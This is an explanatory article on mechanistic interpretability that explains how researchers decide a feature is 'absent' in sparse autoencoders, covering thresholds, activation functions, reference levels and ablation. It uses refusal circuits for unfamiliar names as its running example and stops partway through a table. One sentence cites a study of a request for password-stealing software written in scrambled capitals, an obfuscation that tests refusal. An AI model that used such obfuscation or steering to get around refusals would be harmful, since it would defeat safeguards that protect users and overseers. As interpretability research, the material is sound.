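# What counts as an absent feature: thresholds, bases and signed directions in neural networks

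## What it means for a feature to be off

A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions, using numbers set by a training process. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or word fragments, and predicts the next token. Engineers choose the training process, but they do not write the rules that the network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those rules from the network's intermediate values. It usually explains networks in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "written in French" or "mentions a dog", that something inside the network represents.

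Most feature-based explanations of a model's behavior cite features that were active. For example, Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced that answer to active features for Texas and for capitals in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Other explanations cite a missing feature, such as when a model declines to answer a question about a person because no feature marked the name as familiar. These explanations depend on how we decide that a feature is missing, and there is more than one way to do so.

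### Activation vectors and directions

At every layer, a language model has a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, the list has 2,048 entries, so you can picture it as an arrow in 2,048-dimensional space. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running total for each token in a vector of this kind, called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this total and adds its output to it.

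A direction is a vector of length one in the same space as the activation vectors. The projection of an activation vector on a direction is the signed amount of the vector that lies along it, computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. In two dimensions, the vector (3, 4) has projection 5 on the direction (0.6, 0.8) and projection 0 on the direction (0.8, −0.6), so a long vector can have zero projection on a given direction. The projection is negative when the vector points partly the opposite way.

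Directions matter because of the linear representation hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, divide it into two claims. The first is that the projection on some direction approximately measures how strongly a concept is present, and the second is that adding or subtracting an amount of that direction changes the model's behaviour to match. They find support for the claim that some concepts work this way and substantial evidence against the claim that all of them do. A feature spread over several interacting subspaces has no single projection that could be zero. A feature may also lie along any direction in the residual stream, because no operation singles out the stream's individual entries, so the researcher has to find the direction.

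Researchers use the word "feature" both for a property of the input and for the thing inside the network that represents it. The distinction matters here because either can be absent without the other.

### Superposition

A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for at most 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, and language models need more than that. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) notes that a model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as abstract concepts, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. In superposition, the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

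The price is interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation vector as a sum of feature directions, $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$, where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its direction. If all directions have length one, the projection of $h$ on $w_i$ comes to

$$f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \langle w_i, w_j \rangle,$$

where $\langle w_i, w_j \rangle$ is the overlap of two directions: 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposite. The sum on the right is the interference, and it depends on whichever other features the same input happens to have. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, make it visible. Each pair overlaps by −0.5. Suppose an input has one of the three features at strength 1 and lacks the other two. The three projections are then 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the missing features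 both have a projection well away from zero.

How small the overlaps can get depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues give the relevant limit, the Welch bound, which says that among $d$ directions in $m$ dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least $\sqrt{(d-m)/(m(d-1))}$ in size. By this formula, at most 113 directions in 100 dimensions can all be at angles between 88 and 92 degrees to one another, so the popular estimate of 100,000, repeated in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), is wrong. With 100,000 directions, the bound is 0.1, which puts some pair nearly six degrees off a right angle. The bound is much lower in larger spaces. It is about 0.02 for 32,768 directions in 2,048 dimensions, the size of a dictionary that Kazei (2026) applied to Qwen3-1.7B in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*.

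At overlaps of that size, a single unrelated feature adds very little to a projection. Few features are present on any one input, so the total contribution from unrelated features is usually small too, though rarely exactly zero. A projection of 0.01 may come from a trace of the feature or from a dozen unrelated ones, and its value alone is not enough to tell which.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a toy model the researcher knows the directions in advance. In a trained language model the researcher has to find them, and a common tool for the job is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activation vectors of the first. It has an encoder and a decoder:

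$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

For latent $i$, which is entry $i$ of the dictionary, the encoder multiplies the activation vector $x$ by row $i$ of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and adds a constant. The function $\sigma$ keeps the result if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero, which gives the latent's value. The decoder multiplies this value by column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the latent's direction. It then sums these products over all the latents and adds another constant to get $\hat{x}$, which should be close to $x$. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual convention that a latent is active when its value is above zero, so a latent whose value is zero is off.

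Training a sparse autoencoder penalises both reconstruction error and activity among the latents, and the second penalty makes the description sparse. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 65,000 latents for Qwen3-1.7B and aimed for 80 or 160 active latents per token. More than 99 per cent of the latents are therefore off on any token. Because it is normal for a latent to be off, an explanation that relies on a particular latent being off needs a reason why that zero mattered and the tens of thousands of others did not.

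A latent's encoder row, which is used to compute whether the latent is on, has separate weights from the decoder column that gives the latent its direction. The quantity that determines whether the latent is on is therefore generally not the projection onto that direction, though the two usually rise and fall together.

### Interventions and inhibition

A latent that is active whenever a model behaves in some way may play no part in causing that behaviour. To test whether it does, researchers change an internal value, let the rest of the network compute as usual, and record the effects downstream. One such intervention, ablation, sets a latent to a value that represents its absence, normally zero. Another, steering, adds a multiple of a direction to the activation vector.

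In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found two latents in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One is active almost only on names of athletes, films, cities and songs about which the model can recall facts, and the other almost only on names about which it cannot. They then asked Google's chat-tuned version of the model 100 questions about unfamiliar names while steering it with these latents. Adding the "unknown" direction raised refusals to almost 100 per cent, while adding the "known" direction lowered them only slightly. The added vectors were large, about twice the length of the activation vector itself.

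One unit inhibits another when a higher value of the first lowers the value of the second. Suppose unit B receives a steady positive input and a negative input from unit A. B stays at zero while A is active, and the positive input makes it fire when A is off. The natural description is that B fired because A was off, which is a claim of causation by absence, where an effect occurs because something else did not.

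Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to contain a circuit of this kind. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball", but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it apologises and replies that it has no record of such a person. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that receive positive input from features active on almost any chat prompt, which makes refusal the default. Features for known entities and known answers inhibit this group. On the Jordan prompt, these inhibiting features are active and the "can't answer" features are weak or off. On the Batkin prompt, the inhibiting features are off, so the model refuses.

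The standard way of drawing such circuits leaves out inhibitors that were off. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on method, describes a graph in which the influence of one feature on another equals the activation of the first times the weight of the connection. An inhibitor with zero activation therefore has zero influence, however strong the connection, even if another feature became active because the inhibitor was off. The paper's remedy is to compare pairs of prompts, such as Jordan and Batkin, and to keep every feature that was active on at least one of the two.

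Ablating an absent feature changes nothing, because its latent is already zero, so the experiment has to switch the feature on instead. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model stopped apologising and named an apparently random sport, such as chess. Inhibiting the same features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical". These results are good evidence that the features are connected to refusal, but weaker evidence that this connection accounts for the ordinary refusal, since the interventions needed strengths far above the features' natural values. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt also did not make the model refuse.

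Gemma complicates this further because its dictionary contains a latent that is active on unfamiliar names. The same refusals can therefore also be explained by the presence of a feature, with the model declining because the "unknown" latent was on. Ferrando and colleagues edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along that latent's direction, and refusals dropped sharply.

Other models have the opposite default. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which refused 147 of them, all about events after its training data ended. One latent in the dictionary was a clear marker of refusal, active on all of the refusals and on 49 per cent of the wrong answers. Kazei searched all 32,768 latents for a comparable marker of confident wrong answers and found none. Attempting an answer looks like the default in this model, so a claim of causation by absence would be that the model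 made something up because no refusal feature stopped it. Kazei cautions that the dictionary captured only about half of the variation in the activation vectors, so a signal could exist that no latent represents.

### Three senses of absence

"The feature was absent" can mean that the concept is missing from the input, that a latent is zero, or that the activation vector has no projection on the feature's direction. The second meaning depends on a particular dictionary and its threshold, while the third describes the state of the network. In a simple case all three hold, as when a word does not begin with S, the "starts with S" latent is zero, and the activation vector is orthogonal to the "starts with S" direction.

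A latent can be off even when the concept it is named after is in the input, the concept's direction is in the activation vector and the model uses it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found such a case in *A is for Absorption*. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 is active on most tokens that begin with S, but it is off on the word "short". The model can still give the first letter of "short", and a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the activation vectors, still detects the S. Latent 1085, which is active on variants of the word "short", supplies the "starts with S" component instead. Its direction overlaps with the probe's by only 0.12, about a fifth of the figure for 6510, but its value on this token is about five times 6510's usual value, so it contributes roughly as much "starts with S" as 6510 would have. Ablating 1085 damaged the model's answer far more than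 ablating any other latent. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from 1085, ablating what was left had no significant effect.

This results from how the SAE is trained. The token "short" always begins with S, so a dictionary with one latent for each property would need two active latents for this word. A single latent whose direction contains both properties reconstructs the vector just as well. The sparsity penalty favors using one latent, so the encoder learns to keep the general latent off for "short". Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and they found it in every language-model SAE they tested.

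Some latents miss their concept even though no other latent fires in their place. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) counts a miss as absorption only when another latent fires instead, and across dictionaries the overall miss rate is barely correlated with the absorption rate (0.15). Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured misses of every kind. They had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated a latent, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. Of 1,347 latents with a clear interpretation, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poor texts do not explain these misses, since human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79 per cent of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83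 per cent of genuine examples. Most latents did well on this test, so a zero is usually informative, but for any single latent it is not a reliable sign that the concept is missing.

The projection can also be zero while the concept is present. Shi and colleagues describe a toy network that stores two features in one dimension, along opposite directions. If an input has both at equal strength, they cancel, the activation is 0, and a decoder detects neither. An input with neither feature also gives exactly 0, so no decoder or later layer can tell the two inputs apart. The features are absent from the network's state even though they are present in the input. A test can also wrongly suggest absence in this network. When both features are rare, a decoder that separates positive from negative values recovers them almost perfectly, but the best linear probe never explains more than half of the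 variation in either.

### The running example

A small example illustrates the problem, using hypothetical numbers and a circuit modelled on the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppose a direction represents "the model knows this name", and let $t$ be the projection of the activation vector on it. A later unit, "decline to answer", has a default value of 1, which falls by 2 for each increase of 1 in $t$ but cannot go below zero. A part of a network whose output depends on a projection in this way is called a reader of that projection. This reader can be built in two ways.

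The linear reader, a neuron with a weight of −2 along the direction and a bias of 1, computes $\max(0,\ 1 - 2t)$. The rectified reader first replaces any negative $t$ with zero, so it computes $\max(0,\ 1 - 2\max(0, t))$. This happens in a network when an earlier neuron has already cut $t$ off at zero. The table also shows the value of a latent that equals $t$ when $t$ is positive and zero otherwise.

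| Projection $t$ | Latent, $\max(0, t)$ | Rectified reader | Linear reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.8 | 0 | 1 | 2.6 |

When $t = 0.5$, the name is familiar and the unit does not fire. When $t = 0$, the unit's activation is 1 whichever way the network is built, and raising $t$ to 0.5 by hand would stop it from firing. The Batkin experiment has the same pattern, and it seems fair to say that the unit fired because the feature was off.

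The other rows are harder to interpret. At $t = 0.3$ the latent is on and the unit still fires, at 0.4. A researcher who dismissed every activation below 0.35 as noise would record the feature as off and might give the same explanation as before. At $t = -0.8$ the latent is zero, as it is at $t = 0$, so its value does not distinguish the two inputs. The rectified reader also gives the same output for both. The linear reader, however, fires at 2.6, and setting $t$ to zero by hand would bring it down to 1. The extra 1.6 therefore came from something other than the lack of a positive "known name" signal.

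When the "decline to answer" unit fires, the absence of the feature may have caused it. That causal claim may be a fact about the network, or it may hold only under one choice of threshold, of direction and of the value that counts as absent.

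## Thresholds: when a small activation counts as zero

A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes a number for each latent, called its pre-activation, before applying any threshold. The activation function $\sigma$ then converts the pre-activation into the latent's value. This step produces the zeros, since almost no pre-activation is exactly zero, even when the input is unrelated to the latent's feature.

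Small activations are counted as zero because interference from the other features on an input nearly always raises or lowers a latent's value a little. If these contributions were positive as often as negative, a dictionary that removed only the negative values would have about half of its latents active on every token.

A sparse description therefore needs a cut-off above zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes a typical case in which the pre-activation is high when the feature is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. Where the two ranges overlap, any cut-off misclassifies some activations, and raising it removes more interference but also discards more weak, genuine occurrences of the feature.

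### Five activation functions

The common designs differ in where the cut-off lies and in what can move it. In the table, $z$ is the latent's pre-activation.

| Activation function | Value of the latent | Off when | Do other latents matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, z)$ | $z \le 0$ | No |
| JumpReLU | $z$ if $z > \theta$, otherwise 0 | $z \le \theta$ | No |
| TopK | $\max(0, z)$ if $z$ is among the $k$ largest on the token, otherwise 0 | $k$ other latents have larger pre-activations, or $z \le 0$ | Yes, on the same token |
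| BatchTopK, in training | As TopK, but with the $b \times k$ largest in a batch of $b$ tokens | $z$ is outside that group, or $z \le 0$ | Yes, anywhere in the batch |
| Gated | $\max(0, m)$ if $g > 0$, otherwise 0 | $g \le 0$ or $m \le 0$ | No |

A ReLU latent can have a cut-off above zero, because training can make the encoder's constant negative. With a constant of −0.2, the weighted sum of the activation vector's entries must exceed 0.2 for the latent to turn on.

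JumpReLU has a positive threshold, $\theta$. It leaves values above $\theta$ unchanged and sets the rest to zero. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used it for a public collection of more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models. Each latent has its own learned threshold, as in the JumpReLU design that He and colleagues describe for Qwen. A pre-activation of 0.3 can therefore count as on for one latent and off for another in the same dictionary.

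TopK fixes the number of active latents and has no threshold to learn, so whether a latent is on depends on the other latents' pre-activations. Suppose $k$ is 2 and the "known name" latent of the running example has a pre-activation of 0.3. If the strongest other latents are at 0.9 and 0.25, it is on. If an unrelated topic in the same sentence raises the 0.25 to 0.4, it is off. In both cases the projection $t$ is 0.3 and the "decline to answer" unit outputs 0.4. An explanation that attributes the refusal to the latent's absence would apply only to the second input, although nothing that affects the refusal has changed.

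BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, but during training, whether a latent counts as active depends on unrelated text in the same batch. After training, researchers remove this dependence by converting the dictionary to a JumpReLU with one threshold for all latents, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes.

For each latent, the Gated design computes a gate score $g$ and a magnitude $m$, each with its own constant. This rule usually reduces to a threshold. In the original design, the magnitude's weights are a positive multiple of the gate's weights, so $g$ is positive exactly when $m$ exceeds some fixed value, which makes the rule a JumpReLU.

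### Detecting a feature and measuring it

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) proposes the Gated design to address a problem with ReLU SAEs. The paper separates two uses of a latent's value. Whether the value is zero shows if the feature is present, and its size shows how strong the feature is. ReLU SAEs are normally trained with an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of all latent values. The penalty helps with detection because it drives unneeded latents to zero, but it also makes the features that are present look weaker than they are.

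Their example has a single feature at strength 1 and a penalty weight of 1. If the latent reports $f$, the loss is

$$(1 - f)^2 + f,$$

which is smallest at $f = 1/2$. The trained latent reports half of the true strength, and the description is no sparser for it, since one latent is active either way. They call this effect shrinkage.

A similar problem arises without any penalty. Suppose interference reaches 0.2, and the encoder's constant is lowered to −0.2 to screen it out. This also subtracts 0.2 from every feature above the cut-off, so 0.5 becomes 0.3 and 1 becomes 0.8. Scaling up the decoder cannot correct both, because multiplying by 5/3 restores the 0.5 but turns the 1 into 1.33. In a single ReLU, the same constant sets the cut-off and affects the size of the values above it, and the two need different constants.

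Separating the decision about whether a latent is active from the estimate of its size improved reconstruction. On models of up to seven billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for comparable quality. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs at every level of sparsity, and at least as well as TopK SAEs.

The gain makes zeros harder to interpret. A ReLU latent's value falls gradually to zero, so inputs just above and just below its cut-off get nearly the same value. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.5 jumps from 0 to 0.5, so a pre-activation of 0.49 gives 0 and one of 0.51 gives 0.51. Its nonzero values are more accurate, but a zero covers a wider range of states, including some in which the feature is present at moderate strength.

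### A threshold as a price

What sets the threshold? Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, give a clean answer by deriving three of the functions above from the penalties that a designer might put on active latents. They start from sparse coding, the problem of finding latent values $z$ that reconstruct an activation vector $x$ both accurately and cheaply:

$$\min_{z}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - (Dz + b)\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z).$$

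The columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions, $b$ is a constant, $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. A standard method for such problems, proximal gradient descent, alternates between two moves. It adjusts the latent values to reduce the reconstruction error, which gives a list of numbers $u$. It then replaces $u$ with whichever $z$ minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - u\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z).$$

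Starting from all zeros, with a step size of 1, the adjustment gives $u = D^{\top}(x - b)$, which is a weighted sum of the activation vector plus a constant. If training may choose those weights and that constant freely, $u$ is exactly the pre-activation of an SAE, and the replacement move is its activation function. Their Lemma 1 works out this function for three penalties, all of which also forbid negative values:

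- If $R$ is the sum of the latent values (L1), the function is $\max(0, u - \lambda)$, a ReLU shifted by $\lambda$.
- If $R$ is the number of nonzero latents (L0), the function is a JumpReLU with threshold $\sqrt{2\lambda}$.
- If $R$ allows at most $k$ nonzero latents and costs nothing otherwise, the function is TopK.

To prove the JumpReLU case, we can consider one latent with a positive pre-activation $u$, because the total loss is a sum of separate terms for each latent. Leaving the latent at zero adds $u^2/2$ to the reconstruction error. Switching it on at value $u$ removes that error but adds a penalty of $\lambda$. Switching it on therefore lowers the total loss when $u^2/2 > \lambda$, which means $u > \sqrt{2\lambda}$. A penalty weight of 0.125 gives a threshold of 0.5, and 0.02 gives 0.2.

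On this account, a latent is off when the improvement in reconstruction is too small to be worth the price of one more active latent. The designer picks the price. The L1 case also explains shrinkage, since the shift by $\lambda$ applies to every value that survives. TopK has no price but a budget, so its effective threshold is the $k$-th largest pre-activation, which moves from token to token. (Zhu and colleagues go on to drop the ban on negative values in a design of their own.)

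The factor of one half in the lemma's reconstruction term is a convention, and the JumpReLU paper leaves it out. Without it, a penalty weight of 0.25 gives a threshold of 0.5, so penalty weights from different papers are not directly comparable. The lemma also has a single $\lambda$ and therefore a single threshold, whereas real SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent along with their other parameters.

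Learned thresholds follow the same logic. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived the slope of the average JumpReLU loss with respect to one latent's threshold. The slope is zero when, among tokens whose pre-activation is right at the threshold, keeping the latent on improves reconstruction by an average amount equal to the penalty weight. For a latent with no overlapping neighbours, this gives the lemma's answer, adjusted for the missing factor of one half. If other active latents already cover part of the same direction, the gain is smaller and the threshold tends to settle higher, so a learned threshold depends partly on which other latents the dictionary contains.

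A more important limitation for explanations of behaviour is that the calculation does not account for how later layers use the activation vector. The penalty is measured in units of error in that vector. In the running example, the reader has a weight of −2 on the "known name" direction. If the weight were −20, the same change in $t$ would affect the reader ten times as much, but the threshold would be the same.

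### The running example at 0.3

On the input with $t = 0.3$, the network's "decline to answer" unit outputs 0.4. The table shows what four encoders output on this input, assuming their pre-activations equal $t$ exactly, and what the unit would output if it received the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the real activation vector.

| Encoder | Latent's value | Implied "decline" value |
|---|---|---|
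| ReLU, no shift | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| ReLU shifted by 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.2 (weight 0.02) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 (weight 0.125) | 0 | 1 |

The "known name" feature was lowering the unit's output without bringing it to zero, since setting $t$ to zero by hand raises the output from 0.4 to 1. Under the threshold of 0.5 the latent counts as off, so the natural explanation is that the unit fired because the feature was absent. That explanation implies an output of 1, two and a half times the actual value. Under the threshold of 0.2 the latent counts as on, the implied value is right, and the feature's absence no longer looks like the cause.

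The familiar name, at $t = 0.5$, is a worse case for the higher threshold because it lies exactly on it. The loss there is 0.125 whether the latent is on or off. Zhu and colleagues' formula keeps the latent on at a tie, whereas He and colleagues' formula sets it to zero. If it is zero, the description implies a "decline" value of 1 for a name that the network recognises and does not decline.

The thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 belong to dictionaries that the researcher trained after the network, and swapping dictionaries doesn't change any of the network's outputs. The network has its own cut-offs. The rectified reader discards negative values of $t$, and the "decline" unit outputs zero once $t$ reaches 0.5, which matches the dictionary threshold of 0.5 only by coincidence. Treating $t = 0.3$ as zero would be harmless if every reader gave the same output for both values, but here both readers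 output 0.4 at $t = 0.3$ and 1 at $t = 0$.

Researchers may still have to choose a threshold when they work with a network's own neurons. As a baseline for their dictionaries, Ameisen and colleagues took a model's neurons and set every activation below a chosen threshold to zero. They tried a range of thresholds and found that strong activations were easier to interpret than weak ones.

### Adding an adjective

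If most latents were either clearly on or clearly off, the exact threshold would rarely matter. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested how stable the set of active latents is when a phrase changes but its subject stays the same. They put 200 nouns into the sentence "This is a …", recorded which latents were active on the noun, and then added up to five fitting adjectives, one at a time. If latents tracked the properties of the thing described, changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel" would leave the shovel latents on and activate some latents for yellow.

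Adding adjectives typically turned off between 20 and 60 per cent of the latents that had been active on the bare noun, in models from Gemma 3 270M to Gemma 3 27B and in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The share grew with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the model, and the first adjective usually turned off the most latents. A TopK dictionary can't avoid losing some, because every newly active latent forces another one out, but the other designs don't have this constraint. Sufficiently wide ReLU SAEs trained on artificial activation vectors made from known features kept nearly all of the expected latents when two features were combined.

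They then looked at the pre-activations behind the zeros. A latent can be off because its pre-activation is a little too low, or because the activation vector points well away from what the latent detects. They sorted pre-activations into a near-zero band, from $-\theta$ to $\theta$, and a negative region below $-\theta$. For JumpReLU dictionaries, $\theta$ was the learned threshold, and for the others they set it to 0.1. In Gemma 3 270M, they examined the lost latents that the same dictionary had detected at an earlier layer, which made up about 60 per cent of the losses in the middle layers. On the noun, around 80 per cent of these were in the near-zero band and few were in the negative region. The results for Llama were similar. In Mistral, nearly all were in the negative region, and in GPT-2 Small, neither region held a substantial share.

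The Gemma result suggests that most of these latents faded without another feature pushing them down. The label "near-zero" can mislead, though, because the band is as wide as the threshold, and a pre-activation within it can still have a large effect downstream. In the running example with a threshold of 0.5, the value 0.3 would count as near zero, yet it changes the "decline" unit from 1 to 0.4.

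Differences between the models are also hard to interpret. Mistral's band was fixed at 0.1, a value derived from an argument about angles between unit vectors, but real activation vectors don't have unit length. With a wider band, some of Mistral's negative latents might have counted as near zero. GPT-2's dictionaries use TopK, which sets a latent to zero if $k$ others are stronger, even when its pre-activation is well above 0.1. Such a latent would fall in neither category, which may be why the categories covered so little.

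Why the latents fade is unclear. To test whether interference was the cause, the researchers added random mixtures of dictionary directions to the noun's activation vector. In the Gemma models, mixtures with only positive coefficients caused losses of about the right size in some early and middle layers, but they did not reproduce the rise in losses with depth. Absorption, where a specific latent takes over from a general one, also fits the results poorly, because the Gemma dictionaries were trained with a method designed to reduce it and still had losses that followed the same trends as the others.

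Whatever their cause, these losses offer a quick way to check claims about absent features. Suppose someone attributes a model's answer about a shovel to a certain latent being zero. Adding "yellow" to the prompt may well switch that latent on. If it does and the answer stays the same, the zero probably didn't produce the answer.

### Close calls under noise

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how small the gap between active and inactive latents can be under TopK. Their dictionaries had 2,048 latents for a one-layer language model, with 256 active on each token. In a trained dictionary of this kind, the gap between the 256th and 257th largest pre-activations had a median of 0.0001 and was at most 0.0006 in 99 per cent of cases. Neighbours in a sorted list of about two thousand numbers are bound to be close, but the result still means that the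 weakest latent counted as present and the strongest counted as absent have almost the same pre-activation.

They also trained variants that add random noise to the pre-activations before the selection, and ran the same token through a trained variant twice. They compared the two sets of active latents using the Jaccard index, the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. The index ranged from 0.075 to 0.29, depending on the amount of noise, while two random sets of 256 would score 0.067. A score of 0.11, for example, means only about 50 of the 256 latents were the same in both runs. JumpReLU variants scored about 0.71, or roughly 220 shared latents out of 270, when the noise was moderate and their number of active latents was close to the target.

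Even the smallest amount of noise was at least 80 times the gap at the cut-off, whereas an ordinary SAE has no noise and gives the same set of active latents every time for the same input. The model was also tiny, and one latent in eight was active, against fewer than one in a hundred in the Qwen dictionaries. For these reasons, the absolute numbers should not transfer. The comparison between the two rules is more convincing because it has a simple explanation. With a threshold, noise on one latent affects only that latent, while under TopK it can also change whether others are active.

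With a learned threshold, the JumpReLU variants averaged only 122 and 203 active latents at the two highest noise levels, against a target of 256, because noise pushed pre-activations below the threshold faster than training could lower it. So some latents were again off for reasons unrelated to the input.

### What the zeros leave out

We can test whether a network also ignores the small activations that a dictionary discards as noise by replacing the activation vector with the dictionary's reconstruction partway through the model and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. The predictions did get worse when Lieberum and colleagues tried this with the Gemma Scope SAEs. The damage was consistently greater for dictionaries of the residual stream than for dictionaries of a single sublayer's output, although both left a similar share of the variation unexplained. They conjecture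 that even small errors in the residual stream matter because later layers receive everything from earlier ones through it.

This shows that some of what SAEs leave out affects the output. It is weaker evidence about thresholds in particular, because the reconstruction error combines features that fell below their thresholds, features with no latent in the dictionary, and errors in the values of active latents. We can't tell from the rise in loss how much each contributed.

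The same leftovers appear in the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, which list only latents above their thresholds. Whatever the active latents fail to reconstruct goes into "error nodes", which feed into other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. In the running example with a threshold of 0.5, such a graph would show a steady input of 1 to the "decline" unit and an error node that subtracts 0.6. The arithmetic would be right, and a careful reader would see that something was inhibiting the refusal, but the graph would not label it "known name".

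Without the error nodes, the latents often fail to reproduce the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues built a version of an 18-layer model in which dictionary latents replaced the neurons, with no correction for errors. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of the test prompts, which excluded cases where the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident. They also studied Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled capital letters. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

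## The reference level: which value stands for absence

A threshold of 0.2 and a negative projection are both defined relative to a starting point. The previous section used zero, where the activation vector has no component along the direction. But zero need not be neutral for the network, and possibly no input ever produces it. An experimenter who removes a feature has to replace it with some value, and that value, the reference level, determines what "absent" means in the experiment.

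### Where the scale starts

Researchers mostly use one of four reference points: raw zero, the constant vector that an SAE's decoder adds, the mean activation over a dataset, or the activation on a contrasting input, such as the Jordan prompt when the input is the Batkin prompt. Moving the origin to a point $x_0$ subtracts the constant $d \cdot x_0$ from every projection on the direction $d$. Suppose the dataset mean of the "known name" projection $t$ is 0.5. The input with $t = 0.3$ is then at 0.3 measured from zero and at −0.2 measured from the mean.

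When every latent is off, an SAE outputs the decoder's constant, also called the decoder bias, which *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes as the baseline reconstruction. Switching off a single latent also leaves this constant in place. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) set latents in Gemma 2 2B to zero and held the SAE's reconstruction error fixed. This subtracts the latent's contribution but keeps whatever the constant, the other latents and the error add along the same direction. If the constant supplies 0.2 of the 0.3 in our example and the latent supplies 0.1, switching the latent off leaves $t$ at 0.2. The "decline to answer" unit then outputs 0.6, whereas removing the whole projection would give 1.

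Training chooses the constant to make reconstruction accurate. Because nothing penalises it, it can absorb any average error, and *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) uses this to rewrite the training problem in terms of mean-subtracted activations. The best constant works out to

$$b_{\text{dec}} = \bar{x} - W_{\text{dec}}\,\bar{f},$$

the mean activation minus the average contribution of the latents. With a mean of 0.5 along our direction and latents that contribute 0.3 on average, it is 0.2. So "every latent off" generally corresponds neither to raw zero nor to the average input, and there may be no input that looks like it.

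A badly placed origin can even switch latents off for good. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split a latent's pre-activation at the start of training, when the SAE's constants are zero, into

$$w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu),$$

where $w$ is the latent's encoder row and $\mu$ is the mean activation. The term $w \cdot \mu$ is the same for every input. In their illustration, one entry of the activation vector is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on that entry gets a constant +10 and is on for every input. With a weight of −0.01 it gets −10 and is never on, so its zeros carry no information about any input.

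Many SAE designs subtract the decoder's constant from the activation vector before encoding, so training can correct the problem by moving that constant towards the mean. In Simon and colleagues' simulations with a large offset, this was slow, and most latents were still dead after two million steps. Subtracting the mean beforehand worked much better. It cut the share of latents dead at the start from 83 per cent to almost none for ESM3, a protein model, and from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent for AlphaFold3. The language models in the study are less affected, since the researchers could train SAEs without dead latents for all of them.

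### Four kinds of ablation

Common ablation methods differ in their reference level. Zero ablation inserts 0. Mean ablation inserts the average over a dataset. Resample ablation inserts the value from another input, drawn at random. Optimal ablation inserts the constant that changes the model's output least on average over a dataset.

To compare the methods on the running example, we need the whole dataset, not only its mean. Suppose half of its names are unknown to the model ($t = 0$) and half are well known ($t = 1$). The mean is 0.5, although no name has that value. The table shows what each method does to the input with $t = 0.3$, for which the "decline" unit's original output is 0.4.

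| Ablation | What "without the feature" means | New $t$ | "Decline" output |
|---|---|---|---|
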